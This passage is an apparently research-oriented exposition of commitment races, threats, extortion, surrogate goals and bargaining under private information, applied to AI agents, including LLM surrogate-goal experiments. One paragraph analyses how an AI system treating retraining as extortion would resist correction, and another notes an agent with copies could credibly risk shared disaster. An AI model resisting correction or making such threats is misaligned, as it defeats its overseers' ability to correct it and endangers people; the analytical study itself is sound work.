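Chicken shows how the danger arises. With Clifton's payoffs, drivers who choose at random in equilibrium each go straight one time in ten, so they crash one time in a hundred. This depends on each driver judging the other correctly. A driver who thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the other will go straight expects 0.45 from going straight (0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10) and −0.05 from swerving, so she commits to going straight by throwing out her steering wheel. If both drivers make this mistake, they crash every time. An agent that commits before it can observe its rival has to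 rely on a similar guess about what the rival will do.

Haste adds to the danger even when nobody guesses wrongly. In Schelling's example of the letters, suppose that each party signs at a random moment within a ten-day period unless the other's letter has already arrived, and that letters take one day. The parties will sign incompatible commitments 19 per cent of the time. If the wish to be first shortens the period to two days, the figure rises to 75 per cent. If it shortens the period to one day, no letter can arrive in time and a clash is certain.

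Greater transparency might help or hurt. Clifton noted that a country watching its rival closely can detect a doomsday device under construction and respond before it is ready. But transparency also makes commitment more tempting, because a driver in a game of chicken has more reason to throw out the steering wheel if the other driver can see it.

Kokotajlo's most troubling example involves two well-meaning systems. Each resolves to punish bullies, but they define bullying by different standards of fair division and discover this only when they meet years later. He had in mind the Nash solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to get. Suppose the systems must divide 100 units of a resource, and one values every unit while the other has no use for more than 50. The Nash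 solution gives each system 50 units. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first about 67 and the second about 33, which is two thirds of the most each could hope to get. If the first system has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky standard and the second to the Nash standard, they claim about 67 and 50 units, which add up to more than 100. Each sees the other's reasonable claim as extortion and is committed to fighting it.

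One objection is that capable systems would not be so stupid. Kokotajlo replied that they might commit before becoming wiser. Each gains by committing earlier, even though the group would benefit if all learned more first. Another objection is that people rarely carry out ruinous threats. He answered that people cannot easily bind themselves for life, whereas an AI system may only have to change some code. He described his claims as strong but weakly held, and he was not certain that the problem was a big one. He did not estimate how often such races would end badly, and in the arithmetic above the answer varies widely with what agents believe and how fast news travels.

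### Bargaining without equilibrium

Kokotajlo's agents mostly choose between committing now and committing later. DiGiovanni's 2026 model gives agents more options. Two agents, Alice and Bob, dispute a resource, and the model divides their interaction at T, the first time when each knows the single program the other has committed to. After T, Alice and Bob report what they demand and what they will do if the talks fail, such as fighting or leaving the resource alone. The talks end when their demands are compatible or when they lock in incompatible ones.

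Most of the strategy takes place before T. At any time, an agent can commit to some constraint on its program and try to make it verifiable. It can open or close a channel through which it learns about the other agent's commitments. Or it can prepare by thinking further or developing better ways to commit.

Programs in the model can contain conditions. Alice's program might demand everything if it can prove that Bob's would eventually give in, and otherwise accept no less than half and fight if they disagree. If Bob's program would accept anything, Alice gets everything. If Bob submits a copy of her program, neither copy can prove that the other would accept nothing, and the two can settle on half each. But if Bob's program always insists on 60 per cent, the two demands add up to 110 per cent and they fight. Conditions thus let an agent exploit a weak opponent without fighting an equal one,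 but they don't protect it against a stubborn one.

Agents also do not have to choose a whole program at once. A developer could include a norm of equal treatment in bargaining in a public document about how its model should behave, and leave the details open. An agent could hand its remaining decisions to a successor trained to follow a particular theory of rational choice. Partial commitments like these keep some of the benefit of moving early while leaving room to learn.

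Closing a channel is another way to become Schelling's unreachable party. Suppose Alice plans to adopt a sophisticated program but cannot yet credibly commit to it. Bob could commit to high demands in the meantime, but he would want to only if he expected this to influence her. If she shows that no news of his commitment can reach her, he has less reason to make it. DiGiovanni pointed out the risk that Bob may make himself unreachable too, in which case both would commit without knowing what the other had done.

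DiGiovanni left out private information, reputation (the model has only two agents) and the developers' choices. He expected that adding private information and imperfect credibility would not change which measures against conflict look most promising, though he did not show this. He also did not assume that the agents end up in a Nash equilibrium. In an equilibrium, each agent's program is a best reply to the other's, so each must have predicted the other's program correctly or reached the right choice by luck. Before T, the agents don't know each other's programs, and their beliefs about them may be badly wrong. Critch and colleagues had already called for studying what programs do to each other whether or not their designers are in equilibrium. Without the equilibrium assumption, the model shows how a clash can happen but not how likely one is, so it gives no figure comparable to the one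 crash in a hundred.

### Ways out of the race

Nobody would gain by committing first if agents that committed second did not yield, and the best reply to Kokotajlo is based on this. An updateless agent follows the policy it would have chosen before it learned anything about its rival, and keeps to it whatever it learns later. Before the bargaining starts, the house buyer would want a policy of never paying more than, say, $18,000, even to a seller who has sworn to accept no less than $19,000. A seller who knows the buyer has this policy has no reason to swear, so the buyer removes the advantage of committing first without making any threat.

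The reply works only if the seller learns of the policy before he swears; otherwise there is no sale. The buyer also has to choose the figure, and $18,000 is as arbitrary as $16,000 was. An updateless agent must therefore settle in advance how it will respond to every kind of rival, which is why Kokotajlo described going updateless as making many commitments at once. An agent gains by doing this early, when it knows least about the rivals it will meet. The race may then just shift from demands to policies. DiGiovanni also treats a resolution to become updateless as one more commitment.

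Conditional commitments, which people already use, offer another solution. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the examples of legal contracts, which bind each party on condition that the other is bound, and shops' promises to match a competitor's lower price. Price matching also shows that such cooperation can harm outsiders, since it removes shops' reason to cut prices and can leave customers paying what a monopolist would charge.

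Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, built a version for AI agents that learn by trial and error. At each step, every agent proposes an action, sees the others' proposals and decides whether to commit to the joint plan. The plan binds them only if all of them commit, and otherwise each acts as it likes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium that both agents prefer, and they don't have to show each other their code. Two commitments can't clash, since neither takes effect alone. But the environment enforces the agreement, and the rules don't let any agent bind itself unilaterally. Agents that could do so, and expected to win by doing it first, would have little reason to accept such rules.

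*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) made a bolder claim in April 2025, that an agent can resist pressure simply by not modelling its rival until it has committed. Within four days, the post carried a note that this argument had a potentially fatal flaw. If both sides follow the advice, they commit without knowing about each other, like Schelling's correspondents. A more modest claim survived, that the right kind of commitment can stop a small overlap between demands from growing into a disaster.

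A reader's comment on DiGiovanni's post gives numbers for such a scheme. Each side commits to taking 51 per cent. It destroys whatever the other takes above 49 per cent, plus another half point for every point its own share falls short of 51. If both do this, they end up with 47 per cent each, so an overlap of two points destroys six points in total instead of everything. Without the additional half point, a side could demand 70 per cent and still end up with at least 49. With it, if the other side still demands 51 and both punish by the same rule, the side that demands 70 ends up with 28 and its rival with 9. The scheme keeps losses small when demands overlap slightly and makes greedy demands unprofitable, but only if both sides have adopted it. Against a rival committed to fighting over any shortfall, an overlap of two points is still enough to cause a war.

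## Deterrent threats, compellent threats and the definition of extortion

A commitment can make a threat believable, but the threat may still fail because of what it demands. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling contrasted deterrence with threats that demand action, including stopping something already under way. He found no ordinary word for such threats and settled on "compellence".

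### Why compellence is harder

Someone who deters can set up a threat and wait, but someone who compels usually has to start the harmful action, and must be able to stop it when the other side complies. For example, a driver who parks across a road has made a deterrent threat, and the next driver must decide whether to hit him. To compel him to move, she has to drive at him too fast to stop, yet leave him enough time to get out of the way.

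A deterrent threat needs no deadline, because it takes effect whenever the other side crosses the line. A compellent threat does need one. If the deadline is too short, the target cannot comply in time, and if it is too long, the target has no need to comply. A compellent demand is also harder to state clearly, because "go back" doesn't specify how far, as "stop where you are" does.

Every threat also needs an assurance. "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the target believes that stopping will keep him safe. Someone who deters proves this by not shooting, day after day. Someone who says "move back a mile and I won't shoot" must also convince the target that no demand for a second mile will follow, which is hard to prove in advance.

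The payoffs in Clifton's threat game show how much assurance matters. The target loses 5 if it gives in and 10 if it refuses and is punished, so it should give in only if the risk of punishment for refusing is above a critical level of one half. If it thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the threatener will punish it even if it gives in, its average loss from giving in rises to 8 and the critical risk to 80 per cent. If it thinks that chance is one half or more, the threat cannot make giving in the better choice.

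Compliance with a compellent threat is also easier to see than compliance with a deterrent one. China never had to admit that American threats kept it away from Quemoy, an island held by its Nationalist rivals, because it could claim that it would attack when it chose. The Soviet Union could not claim that it had been about to remove its missiles from Cuba anyway. The threat itself therefore makes giving in worse for the target, by making it humiliating. In Clifton's game, if humiliation lowered the target's payoff from giving in by 3, the critical risk would rise to 80 per cent, as it did with the weak assurance.

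Some threats fall between the two types. The American blockade of Cuba in 1962 was meant to compel, since the missiles were already on the island. But once the ships were in position, the navy could wait, and the Soviet government had to decide whether its freighters would sail on. Schelling thought the United States was lucky to find a compellent threat with some of the advantages of deterrence.

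Some of these difficulties would be different for artificial agents. If the target can read an agent's program, the agent might be able to prove that it will make no further demands, which a government cannot do. Deadlines could be a worse problem when an agent threatens people. Schelling warned that a government does not make decisions the way an individual does, because officials have to work through parties, ministries and chains of command. A deadline that seems generous to a fast agent might leave officials no time to comply. An agent that backs down in private loses only what it hands over, but if other agents are watching, it may face more demands.

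### Making a costly threat plausible

*The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968) lists four ways to make a costly threat plausible. A threatener can bind himself irrevocably, put up a forfeit, make the victim unsure what it would be rational for the threatener to do, or appear irrational, which Ellsberg noted Hitler could do without pretending.

The threatener also takes a risk. In Clifton's game, he gains 5 if the target gives in and loses 2 if it doesn't, so a threat that he is bound to carry out is worth making only if he thinks the probability that the target will give in is greater than 2/7. Neither side can observe the probability it needs to know. Ellsberg concluded that successful blackmail is an art because estimates of payoffs and risks are subjective.

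Schelling gave uncertainty a more exact role in chapter 8 of *The Strategy of Conflict*, "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance". Saying that one *may* punish usually weakens a threat, because it admits that one could choose not to. Schelling argued that such a threat can work if the threatener does not fully control the final decision. Someone in a rowing boat who says "row, or I'll tip us both into the water" is hard to believe. If he starts rocking the boat, his companion has a reason to row, even though neither of them wants to drown.

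Schelling imagined a box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day and starts a total war if a particular number comes up. Its owner cannot stop it until the other side meets his demands. This kind of threat suits compellence, because the punishment often has to begin before the target gives way. Nobody would deliberately start a disaster he was sure to share, but he might accept a small risk of one for a short time. With a 1 per cent risk each week, the chance of disaster over a year of refusal is about 41 per cent. If the target complies after the first week, the total risk is only 1 per cent.

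Schelling defined brinkmanship as the deliberate creation of a risk of war that one does not completely control. He compared the brink to a curved slope that gets steeper, so that nobody on it knows exactly when he will slip. He thought real governments created such risks because officials in a crisis act on incomplete evidence, delegate decisions and misjudge each other's commitments. A limited war could grow into a larger one, so it might deter an aggressor even if the defender expected to lose it.

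For states that use AI, an automated system in the chain of command could add to this risk whether or not anyone intended it as a threat. An artificial agent might be able to write a program that carries out its threat at random, with a published probability. The threat also depends on what the agent would lose. An agent with copies running elsewhere could risk a shared disaster with little fear of its own destruction, which would make its threat more credible and give it less reason to stop.

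### Threats, offers and baselines

In June 1945, French troops were occupying the Aosta Valley in northern Italy against Allied wishes. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until they left, and they did. Schelling described this pressure as "nonhostile" and not quite enough to provoke a military response. It was a threat relative to the supplies the French had been receiving, but if those supplies were a gift that the United States could stop at any time, Truman had only attached a condition to further gifts.

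Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer depends on the baseline against which it is compared. The philosopher Robert Nozick set out this problem in his 1969 essay *Coercion*. On his account, a proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the recipient worse off than in the normal and expected course of events, and an offer if accepting it would leave him better off. A threat amounts to coercion only if the recipient does what is demanded, partly to avoid the threatened consequence.

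Nozick noticed that "expected" can mean either what people predict or what morality requires. In one of his examples, a slave owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what the owner morally ought to do. Nozick tentatively suggested using whichever of the two baselines the recipient prefers, which makes the owner's proposal a threat.

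Suppose one artificial agent, the supplier, rents computing power to another, the customer, for 10 units a month. The computing power is worth 30 a month to the customer, so it gains 20. The supplier now says it will stop supplying the customer unless it pays 25 a month. The customer will gain 5 a month if it pays and nothing if it refuses.

| Baseline | What the customer would gain each month | Is the demand a threat or an offer? |
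|---|---|---|
| Past practice | 20 | Threat |
| Entitlement, with a contract that fixes the price at 10 | 20 | Threat |
| Entitlement, after the contract has ended | 0 | Offer |
| Entitlement, if the customer owns the machines | 30 | Threat, as was the old price |
| No contact at all, with no other source | 0 | Offer |
| No contact at all, if the customer would have bought its own machines for a gain of 12 | 12 | Threat |

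None of these baselines is satisfactory. Past practice penalises generosity, because once a supplier has charged a low price, any later increase counts as a threat. Nozick's rule has the same problem whenever the recipient prefers past practice, unless occasional price rises are part of the normal course of events. A patient threatener can also move the baseline. Schelling described how states erode commitments through intrusions too small to provoke a response, and a supplier could likewise raise its price by 1 each month until 25 was the usual price. The entitlement baseline requires agents to agree on who owns what and which contracts bind them, but they may be arguing about those very questions. The no-contact baseline requires guessing what the customer would have done if it had never relied on the supplier.

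Another test is the threatener's motive. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes a threat as an announcement that one will do something harmful that one would otherwise have no interest in doing. If running the machines costs the supplier 4 a month and nobody else wants them, cutting off the customer loses the supplier 6 a month at the old price of 10. Its only reason to do so would be to extract more money. If another customer would pay 20, the supplier would have stopped serving the first one at 10 anyway, so its statement is closer to a warning.

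This test doesn't rely on history or property, but the customer may not know enough about the supplier's costs and other customers to apply it. A supplier could invent a rival buyer. The test is also too broad. A house seller who says "$19,000 or nothing" but would secretly take $16,000 is announcing a refusal that would harm him too, and most people would call this bargaining rather than extortion.

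### A policy of refusing extortion

Some decision theorists, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argue that an agent should refuse to pay blackmailers even if, once threatened, it would lose less by paying. Such an agent reasons like the updateless house buyer, who fixes a limit before the seller can commit to a price. In Clifton's game, a threatener who knows that the target will refuse expects to lose 2 by carrying out a threat, so it makes no threat. The target then loses nothing, whereas an agent known to give in would lose 5 every time.

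The argument depends on how many threateners respond to the target's policy. Some might threaten regardless, because they committed themselves earlier or cannot predict what the target will do. If a quarter of potential threateners are like this, a target that always refuses loses 2.5 on average, half as much as one that always gives in. If more than half are, always refusing loses more than always giving in.

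An agent with this policy still wants to trade, so it has to tell extortion from a hard bargain. If its definition is too broad, it will turn down profitable deals, and if it is too narrow, extortionists will phrase their demands as prices. The agents it deals with also have to understand the definition, because a threatener who does not realise that a demand counts as extortion has no reason to hold back.

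In the computing example, suppose the customer's baseline is past practice and the supplier's is no contact at all. The supplier considers 25 a fair price for something the customer could not otherwise get. The customer considers it extortion and refuses, although it would gain 5 a month by paying. The supplier switches off the machines, and the two together lose 26 a month, because the computing power is worth 30 and costs 4 to provide. Any price between 4 and 30 would have been better for both.

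The customer, which thinks the supplier has wronged it, may then threaten to damage the supplier's other business until the machines are running again. The supplier has done nothing wrong by its own baseline, so it sees this threat as extortion and refuses in turn. Each agent is following a policy meant to discourage threats, and neither thinks it made the first one. Kokotajlo's two systems with different standards of fair division end up in the same position, but these agents disagree about what counts as an attack, even if they agree on how to divide a gain.

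The consequences could be more serious between an agent and the people who oversee it. A developer might tell a system that it will be retrained unless it stops behaving in some way. If the system's baseline is continuing to operate unchanged, it will regard ordinary oversight as extortion, and a policy of refusing extortion will give it a reason to resist correction. If its baseline is that developers are entitled to retrain it, the developer has made no threat. A developer who wants a system to refuse blackmail from strangers would therefore also have to settle the baseline for the developer's own instructions.

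### Surrogate goals

Tobias Baumann proposed surrogate goals in 2017 as a way to make threats less harmful without first deciding which demands are legitimate. A surrogate goal is an additional goal given to an agent so that others can threaten that goal instead of what the agent or its owner really values. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues give the example of Alice, who threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves a local market. Bob instructs his AI agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob's business is not harmed.

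Clifton modelled this with a target that appoints a representative to face the threatener. The representative, not the target, has the surrogate goal. Each cell gives the payoffs of the target, the representative and the threatener, in that order.

| | Threaten the true goal | Threaten the surrogate goal | Make no threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Give in** | −5, −5, 5 | −5, −5, 5 | 0, 0, 0 |
| **Refuse** | −10, −10, −2 | 0, −10, −1.9 | 0, 0, 0 |

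The threatener does equally well with either threat if the representative gives in, and slightly better with the surrogate threat if it refuses. A rational threatener will therefore never threaten the true goal. The target still loses 5 when its representative gives in, but loses nothing when the threatener carries out the surrogate threat. If the representative gives in 80 per cent of the time, the target loses 4 on average instead of 6.

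This works only if the representative is as likely to give in to surrogate threats as to real ones. Suppose it gives in to real threats 80 per cent of the time but to surrogate threats half the time, because it knows they are harmless. The threatener then expects a payoff of 3.6 from a real threat and 1.55 from a surrogate one, so it still threatens the true goal. Surrogate goals therefore differ from a policy of refusal, because the target must keep its representative as vulnerable as before. Surrogate goals also leave the threatener no worse off, so it has little reason to oppose them, and neither side has to judge who deserves what.

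Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues tested whether language models could respond to a threat to burn money in the same way as to an ordinary threat. They compiled 101 scenarios, each containing an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money. They tried explaining surrogate goals in the instructions, fine-tuning the models (training them further on examples), and using a three-step procedure in which a model checks for a surrogate threat, translates it into the corresponding ordinary threat, and responds to the translation.

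The model performed each step in a separate session, so it could not see that the threat was harmless when it chose its response. This three-step procedure and fine-tuning were about equally good at matching the two responses, and both did much better than instructions alone. The researchers also tested for side effects, such as a model preventing people from burning money when nobody was threatening anyone, or losing other abilities. The three-step procedure had the fewest. The fine-tuning experiments used GPT-3.5, which is much weaker than current models, and the models could only choose between giving in and refusing. The scenarios tested how the threatened agent behaved, not whether a threatener would believe that the agent had a surrogate goal.

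Clifton considered credibility an obstacle, because AI systems are unlikely to have goals that others can easily identify. He suggested that a target might use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing anything else, to show that it has the surrogate goal without showing how it will respond to a threat. Credibility would be even harder for states, because a government could hardly persuade a rival that it minded the burning of money as much as the loss of a city. Someone training an AI agent can at least try to give it such a preference.

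Threats may also become more common. The effect is small with Clifton's numbers, where a threat against the true goal is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 28.6 per cent, and one against the surrogate goal if it is above 27.5 per cent. But real threateners also worry about prosecution and retaliation, and a threat to burn one's own money might carry much less risk of either. A surrogate goal that removed those risks could attract many more threats, and the target would still lose 5 whenever its representative gave in.

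Clifton also saw a danger of regress, because an agent with a surrogate goal may adopt another to protect the first. Each new goal has to reduce the threatener's loss from carrying out a threat a little further. If each reduced it by 0.1, as in the table, the loss would reach zero after twenty rounds. The threatener would then lose nothing by trying, and the target might end up giving away far more than with a single surrogate goal.

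### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer generalised surrogate goals in *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* (2022). They called an improvement safe if it is guaranteed regardless of how the parties would otherwise have played. The guarantee matters because parties often disagree about what would happen without an agreement.

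Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, illustrate this with a version of Chicken.

| | Dare | Swerve | Concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dare** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| **Swerve** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

The column player will never concede, because swerving always gives her a higher payoff. The two players could agree to toss a coin to decide who wins, which would give each 3 on average. But if each expects to dare while the other swerves, each expects 5 and rejects the coin toss. Even players with more modest expectations might pretend to be confident to get better terms.

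Sauerberg and Oesterheld's solution is for the players to write down symbolic moves, called tokens, and to commit in advance to real actions and payments that depend on what both have written. In their example, the payoffs become:

| | Token dare | Token swerve |
|---|---|---|
| **Token dare** | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| **Token swerve** | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

If the row player writes "dare" and the column player writes "swerve", he actually dares, she swerves, and he pays her 3 of his 8 units. If both write "swerve", he still dares and she still swerves, but he pays her 4. If both write "dare", they draw lots to decide whether both swerve or both dare, with a five-in-twelve chance of a crash, which gives the required average of −2.

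Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the incentives are unchanged. In the equilibrium where both players randomize, for example, each dares one time in six in either game. If the players treat the token game as they would have treated the original, both do at least as well as in the original whatever happens, and they need not agree about who would have won.

A token game or payments between players can produce a safe improvement only if the players have better options they would not otherwise use, such as conceding. In Clifton's version of Chicken, the three outcomes without a crash already give the drivers the highest total payoff they can reach, so neither method works. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also let the players sell an outside party a contract whose payout depends on the result of the token game, which makes a safe improvement possible in almost any game where the players'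 total payoff varies. In experiments with randomly generated games, payments between players and the other extensions made safe improvements much more frequent and larger than earlier methods did.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes how agents that can read each other's programs could reach a similar result by renegotiation. Each program first works out what the two agents would do by default. If that outcome is wasteful, such as a war caused by incompatible demands, both programs switch to an outcome that is better for both agents. An agent can keep its bargaining position and add this procedure for when bargaining fails. If the other agent lacks a matching procedure, the default outcome stands.

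All these methods require binding commitments, and they assume that making failure less harmful will not change how the parties bargain. That assumption fails if a negotiator takes more risks because the possible loss is smaller, even though the change in payoffs gives a strictly rational player no reason to do so. A game may also have several safe improvements, some better for one side and some for the other. Either party may then hold out for the one it prefers, as Schelling's buyer and seller each hold out for a better price.

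## The bargaining range and private information

In Schelling's example, a buyer and a seller each know how much the other stands to gain from a sale and disagree only about the price. Governments in a dispute often don't know how well the other side's army would fight or how much loss the other side would accept. To show how this private information can lead to war, Fearon started from the bargaining range, the set of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting.

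### Deriving the range

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100 to each. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p per cent, and fighting costs A an amount *a* and B an amount *b*. War is worth p − *a* to A and 100 − p − *b* to B. A prefers a settlement to war if A gets more than p − *a*, and B prefers it if A gets less than p + *b*. With the figures used earlier, a 60 per cent chance for A and costs of 10 each, the bargaining range runs from 50 to 70.

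The width of the range is the sum of the two costs, here 20, and does not depend on the balance of strength. If A's chance of winning rose to 80 per cent, the range would move to between 70 and 90, but its width would still be 20. The costs are relative to the stake, so a state that cares little about the prize has high costs even if it expects few casualties. The range is narrowest when both sides badly want the prize and fighting would do them little damage.

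Fearon's argument needs three assumptions: that the two sides can divide the prize finely enough or make up the difference with payments, that both know there is a single true probability of victory even if their estimates of it differ, and that neither enjoys gambling for its own sake. If instead each side valued a share by its square, so that half the prize was worth only a quarter as much as the whole, A would hold out for about 71 and B for about 55. Those demands together exceed the prize, so the two sides would fight even though they agreed on the odds. Fearon compared a leader with such tastes to a compulsive gambler and doubted that many had held power, with Hitler as a possible exception.

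### When one side does not know the odds

Conflicting estimates of who would win can hide a bargaining range that exists. If the prize is worth 100 and fighting would cost each side 10, A demands at least 65 when it thinks it has a 75 per cent chance of winning, and B demands at least 40 when it thinks its own chance is 50 per cent. These demands total 105, which is more than the prize. At these costs, the range seems to vanish whenever the two estimates add up to more than 120 per cent.

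The historian Geoffrey Blainey thought that most wars begin with a disagreement of this kind. Fearon asked how rational governments could disagree. He relied on the game theorist John Harsanyi's argument that rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate. If so, the disagreement must come from private information, meaning facts that one side knows and the other cannot observe.

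Suppose A knows its own strength and B does not. A is either strong, with an 80 per cent chance of winning, or weak, with a 40 per cent chance. The costs are still 10 each, so war is worth 70 to a strong A and 30 to a weak one. B makes a single offer, which A accepts if it is at least as good as war.

| B's offer to A | If A is strong | If A is weak |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | A accepts and B keeps 30 | A accepts and B keeps 30 |
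| 30 | A fights and B expects 10 | A accepts and B keeps 70 |

No other offer is worth making. Anything between 30 and 70 satisfies only the weak type and gives it more than it needs, and anything below 30 leads to war with both. If B thinks A is weak with probability w, offering 30 gives it an expected 70w + 10(1 − w), or 10 + 60w. This is more than the safe 30 when w is above one third. If B thinks the two types are equally likely, it offers 30 and expects 40, and half the time there is a war that leaves the two sides 20 worse off in total. B is acting rationally when it accepts this risk in exchange for a good chance of better terms.

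### Why honest talk does not help

A strong A would like to tell B the truth and avoid the war. But suppose B offered 70 to anyone who claimed to be strong and 30 to anyone who admitted to being weak. A weak A would also claim to be strong, so B would learn nothing from the claim and would go back to its original offer. Fearon proved more generally that when announcements do not themselves affect either side's payoffs, and the side making demands does not choose among them at random, it makes the same demand whatever it hears. The risk of war is then the same as if nobody had spoken.

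His example was the crisis of July 1914. Russian officials told Germany that they would not tolerate Austrian military action against Serbia, and they meant it. The German foreign secretary had already written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg", so the warnings had little effect in Berlin.

Evidence of military strength would persuade an opponent better than assurances, but revealing it may destroy the advantage. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at about even if it attacked at once. The two estimates added up to nearly 150 per cent, so the bargaining range would have seemed empty unless the combined costs of war were at least about half the value of the stakes. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and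 knew how far its own army had improved. Its leaders were willing to compromise, but Russia had no reason to believe their assurances, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning less likely.

Fearon questioned how often secrets about strength matter. A government that meets unexpectedly firm resistance should sometimes conclude that its rival is stronger than it had thought. He knew of no clear case in which leaders reasoned this way during a crisis, although they often revised their view of a rival's willingness to fight. He suggested that the difficulty of predicting how a war will go might explain more disagreements about strength than secrets do.

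### Can any procedure guarantee peace?

In the example, B makes one offer and A can only accept or fight. More rounds of talks, or a mediator, might do better. Fey and Ramsay, in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, looked for results that hold for every procedure in which each side can always fight rather than accept a settlement.

They used a theorem called the revelation principle. Instead of negotiating, each side could tell a clerk what it privately knows, and the clerk would negotiate for it exactly as that side would have. If the original negotiation was in equilibrium, neither side would gain by lying to the clerk, because it could have made the same gain by negotiating differently. A clerk who hears the truth can therefore achieve anything negotiators can achieve in equilibrium, so if no clerk can guarantee peace, no negotiating procedure can either.

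Suppose a clerk always arranges peace between A and B. The clerk must give A the same share whatever A reports, or a weak A would claim to be strong. The share must be at least 70, or a strong A would fight, so B keeps at most 30. But war is worth 10 + 40w to B on average, which is more than 30 when w is above one half, so no procedure can rule out war in that case. When w is between one third and one half, a rule that fixed A's share at 70 would keep the peace, because B would accept it rather than fight. But if B could make the offer itself, it would offer A less than 70 and risk war.

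Peace is certain in this example only if the total cost of war is at least as large as the gap between A's chance of winning at its strongest and its average chance. With w at 60 per cent, A's average chance is 56 per cent and the gap is 24 points, but war costs only 20. A strong A needs 70 and B needs 34, a total of 104, so an outsider could make peace possible by adding 4 to the prize of 100. Fey and Ramsay found the same pattern in the case Clifton took from them, where both sides have private information, and described how a third party's subsidy could keep the peace there too.

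Private information about the costs of war is less dangerous than private information about strength. If both sides know that A has a 60 per cent chance of winning, a split of 60 to 40 is at least as good as war for each, whatever the fighting would cost them. The split works because it doesn't depend on what each side privately knows, and Fey and Ramsay showed that any procedure that always keeps the peace in such cases must have this property. A side that can make a final offer may still demand more and risk war.

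### Gartzke's objection

Nearly every dispute involves secrets and reasons to lie about them, but most disputes do not end in war. In *War Is in the Error Term*, Gartzke (1999) concluded that Fearon's account cannot show which crises will become wars. If an observable fact revealed that a rival would refuse an offer, the government making the offer would notice it too and change the offer. The war must therefore result from things that nobody could have observed in advance. Gartzke compared explaining a single war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. The "error term" in his title is the part of a statistical model that the known variables leave unexplained.

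Gartzke supported this with a case in which two states each have an even chance of winning $100. One state makes a demand, and fighting would cost it $20. Only the other state knows its own cost of fighting, which lies between zero and an upper limit of at most $50. He argued that the best demand is one that the average opponent would just accept, so war and peace are equally likely.

The chances are not always equal. If the hidden cost is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $50, Fearon's formula gives a best demand of $65, and the opponent fights only if its cost is below $15, which happens 30 per cent of the time. If the state making the demand would lose $40 by fighting instead of $20, it asks for less and the risk of war falls to 10 per cent. Researchers can therefore use the theory to rank disputes by how dangerous they are, which is useful to anyone trying to prevent war. But Gartzke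 was right that they cannot use it to identify which disputes will end in fighting. Fearon had expected this kind of objection and accepted it, but he argued that researchers must work out how private information causes war before they can ask why it does so in one case and not in another.

### Disclosure on conditions

Researchers on AI conflict have looked for ways an agent could prove what it knows without harming itself. Suppose A could prove its strength at no cost. A strong A would do so, and B would offer it 70. B would then treat silence as a sign of weakness and offer 30, which a weak A would accept. There would be no war. Economists call this process unravelling.

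*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) reviews the cases in which unravelling fails. Disclosure may be costly, and because B need offer a strong A no more than it would get from war, even a small cost may keep A silent. B may not know whether A can prove anything, so silence no longer signals weakness. The proof may also reveal something besides A's strength.

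Their example of the last problem is a country, A, with a weak point in one of two places, which inspectors would find while measuring its strength. Suppose, for illustration, that B would gain 15 and A would lose 25 if B struck the right place, and that B would lose 20 if it struck the wrong one. B would not strike on a guess, because it would lose 2.5 on average. If a strong A lets inspectors in, it gets a settlement of 70 but loses 25 to the strike, leaving it with 45. If it keeps them out and fights, it expects 70. So A keeps them out and fights, even though inspections could have proved its strength.

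DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is to let agents commit to disclosing information only under certain conditions. Each agent submits a device that determines what it will do and to whom it will disclose its information, depending on the devices the others have submitted. For example, A's device could disclose everything to B if B's device rules out a strike on the weak point and gives 80 to a strong A and 30 to a weak one, and otherwise disclose nothing and fight. If B thinks the two types equally likely and submits the matching device, a strong A gets 80 instead of 70, a weak A still gets 30, and B expects 45 instead of 40.

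DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that agents with such devices can reach, in equilibrium, any feasible outcome that gives each agent at least what it could secure if the others hid their information and tried to punish it. Some of these outcomes waste nothing, even where Fey and Ramsay's reasoning rules out certain peace. A weak A can no longer claim a strong A's share, because agents in this model can stay silent but cannot disclose anything false. The devices could also allow trades that would otherwise fail because buyer and seller each hide what the goods are worth to them. But the theorem allows many outcomes, some wasteful, and the agents still have to settle on one.

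The result depends on strong assumptions. The agents must start with the same probabilities for what each might be hiding. They must be able to verify disclosures and make binding conditional commitments, and they need a shared random signal that none of them controls. Like Tennenholtz's program, the devices in the proof also cooperate only with the exact devices they expect.

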